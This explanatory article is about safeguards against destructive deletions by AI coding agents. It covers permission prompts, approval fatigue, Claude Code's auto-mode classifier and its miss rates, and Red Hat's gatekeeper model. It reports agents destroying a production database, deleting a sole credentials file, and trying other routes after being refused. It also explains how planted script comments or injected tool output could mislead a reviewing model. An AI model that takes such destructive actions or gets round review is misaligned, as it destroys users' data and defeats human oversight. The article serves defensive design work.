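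Backups cover that case if the agent can't delete them too. Railway lets customers schedule daily, weekly and monthly backups, which it keeps for 6, 27 and 89 days. Crane complains that these were part of the volume they were supposed to protect. Abdelwahab says that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that deleting the volume had only made the backups look unavailable. Railway now delays deleting backups as well. Customers can protect their data further by keeping a copy with a different provider, under a password or token that isn't stored on the agent's machine.

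A company that makes daily backups can still lose up to a day of work, which for a rental business may include every reservation made since the previous night. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports a case from July in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it, and the backups saved only part of the data.

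## Deciding unclear cases with a person or a language model

Even if a guard resolves every path in a script and identifies exactly which files it will delete, the code doesn't show whether the user wants them deleted. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth, `.env.old`, holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four agents in the study deleted it. The command `rm .env.old` has no variable, no wildcard and no path outside the project, so most of the checks described so far would allow it.

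*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) is a benchmark whose scenarios keep the request, the policy and the effect the same and change only the evidence of authorisation, such as whether someone's permission is still active. A guard that doesn't receive this evidence has to give the same verdict whether or not the action is authorised, so it will be wrong in some cases.

### What a reviewer needs to know

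A person or a language model can decide such cases if they have the script body, the user's request, the script's targets after variables and wildcards are expanded, and whether the loss can be undone. Dana's request to free some disk space covers old build files but not photographs. If the agent deletes the wrong build files, Dana can rebuild them, but she would need a backup to recover deleted photographs.

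Requests are often vague about what the agent may do. Qu and colleagues ran pairs of harmless tasks that differed only in whether the instructions stated what was allowed. Without that statement, the share of Claude Code's runs with an unauthorised action rose from 0 to 17.1 per cent. Users can therefore prevent some unclear cases by stating the limits at the start.

*Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests a system called CAPER, which does a trial run of each command and bases approval on the effects it observes. Every dangerous task in the test has a harmless counterpart that differs only in the tool the command runs. Approvers that relied on text blocked both. Basing approval on predicted effects reduced the harm but not the number of harmless commands blocked, while using observed effects reduced both. The trial run has to happen somewhere it can't damage the real files, and it isn't suitable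 for commands that change a remote service.

### What the 93 per cent figure shows

Most harnesses can ask the user about an unclear command. After many such requests, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem called *approval fatigue*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accept 93 per cent of permission requests. This often-quoted figure comes without a sample size or a breakdown by type of command. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the acceptance rate at 97 per cent.

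A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, since a perfect reviewer would accept 99 per cent of requests if one in a hundred were dangerous. Anthropic points out that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents, and suggests that many approve single commands by reflex. But users may reject a plan because they prefer another design, which is rarely a reason to refuse a single command such as a test run. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, since it may come from habit or pressure to deliver.

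A better test is to plant dangerous requests among the ordinary ones and count how many people refuse. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends planted cases, along with measuring how long reviewers take. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a study of this kind. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. The published totals imply these results:

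| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the commands, and Claude Code's auto mode, in which a language model reviews actions, caught 89 per cent. Requiring approval from both would have stopped only six more commands than auto mode alone. The testers' detection rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. This drop is much stronger evidence of fatigue than the acceptance rate.

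The testers' own files were not at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers at work. Anthropic also sells the product that did better in the comparison, and it reports no false-positive rate for either side of this study.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed working developers and found that 62 per cent were very or extremely concerned about unsafe commands. Yet among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. These answers are self-reported, and developers may understate how often they approve actions this way.

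### A better permission request

One problem with asking a person is that the request may not show what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 31 of them, the user had approved a command without enough information to judge it. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever is in the file.

For Dana, an ordinary request would look like this:

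```
Run this command?
    bash cleanup.sh
```

Dana asked for a cleanup, so the command looks right. A request with the script body and the resolved targets would look like this:

```
Run this deletion?
    Your request:  free some disk space
    Script:        cleanup.sh, line 2
    Code:          rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*
    BUILD_DIR:     not set
    Targets:       /bin, /boot, /etc, /home and others
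    Can be undone: no
```

Dana can object to deleting `/home` without understanding Bash. A check inside the shell can supply these details just before `rm` starts, when the script has only loaded its settings. If there are many targets, the request should show the number of files and list any outside the project first.

*Let the Agent Do It?* similarly suggests showing whether an action can be undone and asking for extra confirmation when it can't. But longer requests take longer to read, so a harness can't show one for every command and has to settle the clear cases itself. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that Claude Code shows 84 per cent fewer requests when it automatically approves commands that run inside a sandbox. This is safe only if the sandbox has the right limits, since one that lets the agent write to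 the whole project would still allow `rm .env.old`.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code in auto mode evaluates an action in this order:

1. It applies the user's allow, ask and deny rules. Auto mode suspends allow rules that would let the agent run any code, such as a rule for all Python commands.
2. It approves actions that only read, and file edits in the working directory, with a few exceptions.
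3. It sends nearly everything else, including most shell commands, to the reviewing model, called the classifier.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's tool calls, except simple lookups. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations and tool output. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, such as `rm -rf`, Claude Code also runs `git status` and gives the classifier the result.

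The classifier's instructions are to judge what an action does rather than how the command looks. For example, if a Python script builds a shell command from pieces, the classifier should judge the finished command. For `bash cleanup.sh`, it can read both files in the earlier tool calls and could detect the misspelling, but Anthropic doesn't report how often it catches such mistakes.

By default, the classifier blocks a forced recursive deletion if the target is a variable that nothing in the conversation sets. The agent can clear the block by writing the actual path into the command. Claude Code treats `rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*` more strictly, as the removal of a critical path, which no allow rule can approve. If the deletion is inside a script, these protections probably depend on the classifier finding it in an earlier tool call.

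A user's request can lift some blocks, but only if it is specific. In its guide to configuring auto mode, Anthropic explains that "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites the history on a server, but "force-push this branch" does. Organisations can also set rules that no user request can override.

Because auto mode relies on the user's words, it offers little protection to someone who asks for the wrong thing. *Ajar* (2026) describes a test in which the instruction to make a call came either from the system prompt (the harness's own instructions to the model) or from the user. When it came from the user, auto mode allowed every call, which may be what most users want.

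### Auto mode's error rates

Anthropic published error rates on three sets of actions when it introduced auto mode. In auto mode, a quick first stage outputs only yes or no, and a second stage reasons about the actions that the first one flags.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone (%) | Both stages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's employees | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5 | 0.4 |
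| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6 | 17 |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8 | 5.7 |

The second stage removes most false alarms but also releases some dangerous actions. The 17 per cent figure is the most relevant to accidents but also the least certain, because it is based on only 52 actions and has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic collected these actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the set leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed.

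In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to force-push.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests written to leave the targets or the risk unclear. Auto mode missed 81.0 per cent of the dangerous actions. More than a third of the actions that changed something were file edits inside the project, which the classifier doesn't review. Among the 160 actions it did review, it missed 70.3 per cent of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9 per cent of the harmless ones.

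These results don't contradict Anthropic's, because the requests were much harder than ordinary work. They are still relevant to accidental deletion, since people who ask for a cleanup often don't say what they want to keep. The test dates from April 2026, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier's model and rules.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test its models against prompt injection. None of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even without any permission checks, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09 per cent, so the classifier had almost no attacks left to stop. Willison would like more independent confirmation before accepting that Anthropic has solved the problem.

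### Red Hat's gatekeeper

Red Hat has built a similar review into its Linux MCP server, which lets a language model diagnose and repair Linux machines. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect models to tools.) RHEL Lightspeed's *Guarded Command Execution* describes an experimental feature in which the model submits a whole script instead of choosing from a fixed set of read-only tools. The process has five steps:

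1. The model submits the script for validation with a description in plain language.
2. A second model, the *gatekeeper*, reviews the script.
3. If the script passes, the model asks the server to run it.
4. If the script would change the system, the server normally asks the user to approve it first. Scripts that only read can run without a question.
5. The server runs the script, in a sandbox where possible.

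The gatekeeper checks that the script matches its description, that it is read-only if the model labeled it so, and that it follows a fixed policy, which forbids most downloads. It also looks for malicious code and security weaknesses, and requires the script to be clear and simple. That last rule makes the agent responsible for writing code that a reviewer can judge. Because the gatekeeper checks the description, the user can read one sentence instead of the whole script.

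This design doesn't need to search for the script body, because the request to the gatekeeper includes it. But the gatekeeper compares the script with the agent's description, not with what the user asked for. If an agent misunderstood the user but described its script accurately, the script could pass, and the user would then have to notice the mistake.

RHEL Lightspeed says security depends on choosing a suitable gatekeeper model. It lists three models it has tested but hasn't yet published their scores, so their detection rates can't be compared with auto mode's. It also calls the sandbox rudimentary. A setting can require approval for every script, but RHEL Lightspeed advises against it because of approval fatigue.

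### Objections to model review

**Overhead.** Each review takes time and computing power. Auto mode limits both by not reviewing file reads or most edits, and by reasoning only about flagged actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, it may slightly affect token use (tokens are the units of text that providers charge for), cost and delay. Anthropic no longer charges subscribers on its individual and team plans for the reviews, but they count towards usage for most other customers. A team that builds its own reviewer can save more time and computing power by letting rules decide the clear cases.

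A language model may give different answers to the same question, and measuring how often takes many repetitions. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tests models on faulty code changes, and its twenty repeated reviews showed only that one model's verdict changed less than about 16 per cent of the time. Fixed rules should therefore cover anything that must never happen. A harness can also store each refusal with a hash of the script, so an agent can't get a different verdict by submitting the same text again.

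A script can contain a comment such as "the user has already approved this", and the model reviewing the script might believe it. For this reason, Anthropic's auto mode removes the agent's explanations from what its classifier sees. It also removes tool output, because planted instructions usually arrive there. When Anthropic included both, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. Comments inside a script are part of the tool call, however, so they may still reach the classifier. A harness could strip comments before the review, but names and quoted text could still mislead the model.

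A model's approval should also never widen what the sandbox permits. In tests of CARE, the model judge allowed many harmful commands that the rules alone would have blocked. If the sandbox still applies after an approval, a command approved by mistake can damage only what the agent could already reach.

### What a refusal should contain

A refusal should give the agent a reason it can act on. In most sessions, auto mode returns the name of the rule that matched, such as "Data Exfiltration". This identifies the type of problem but not which part of the command to change. In the ActPlane tests, agents complied far more often when the refusal came with an explanation. For `cleanup.sh`, a useful message would be:

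```
Not run: cleanup.sh, line 2.
BUILD_DIR is not set, so rm would delete /bin, /boot, /etc, /home ...
You may delete files inside /home/dana/project/build.
Correct settings.env, then list the targets before deleting them.
```

The last line asks for a *dry run*, which shows what a command would do without doing it. `rm` has no such option, but the agent can replace the deletion with a command that prints the same targets:

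```
printf '%s\n' "$BUILD_DIR"/*
```

The shell expands the path as it would for `rm`, so the list would start with `/bin` if the variable were still empty. The agent or the guard can compare the list with the request before `rm` deletes anything.

The agent can also move the files to a holding folder, and the harness can delete them a few days later. If the agent chose the wrong files, they can be restored before then, even if nobody recognised their importance in a dry run. This would have saved `.env.old`. But Dana wouldn't get the disk space back until the harness deleted the files.

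Snapshots make it possible to undo some mistakes without changing the command. Docker's agent software can record a project's files before and after each turn and restore them with an undo command. The snapshots work only inside a Git project, and they leave out files that Git ignores and new files larger than 2 MiB. Many projects configure Git to ignore password files, so a snapshot could miss `.env.old`, and it wouldn't include Dana's photographs.

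### When to stop the agent

Tests by Davidovich and colleagues showed that agents usually keep working after a refusal and look for another route. Runs that met a privilege limit averaged only 1.4 privilege refusals, while runs that met the network limit averaged far more network refusals.

When an agent tries another route after a refusal, it may be doing what the user wants, such as deleting the correct path, or it may be trying again to reach the forbidden result. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, and the agent then continued with a different approach. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit. Auto mode's refusals instruct Claude to find a safer approach and not to work around the block.

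Repeated attempts also give the reviewer more chances to miss a dangerous action. If auto mode's errors were independent, its 17 per cent miss rate would let at least one of three attempts through 43 per cent of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because a reviewer that refuses one version of an action will often refuse a similar one, but it still rises with every attempt.

Auto mode pauses after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The user can also open a list of blocked actions and let Claude retry one. If the classifier returns no verdict, for example because its answer is unreadable, Claude Code blocks the action.

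During an unattended run, nobody is available to decide unclear cases. Anthropic originally ended such runs when they reached the refusal limit, but Claude Code now refuses the action and lets Claude continue. This helps when the rest of the task doesn't depend on the blocked step, but it also lets Claude make further attempts. Docker's agent software can end a run after a set number of model calls. For unattended work near valuable data, a team could set a similar limit on refusals and have the harness save the pending action, its targets and the reasons for the refusals, so that a person can decide later.
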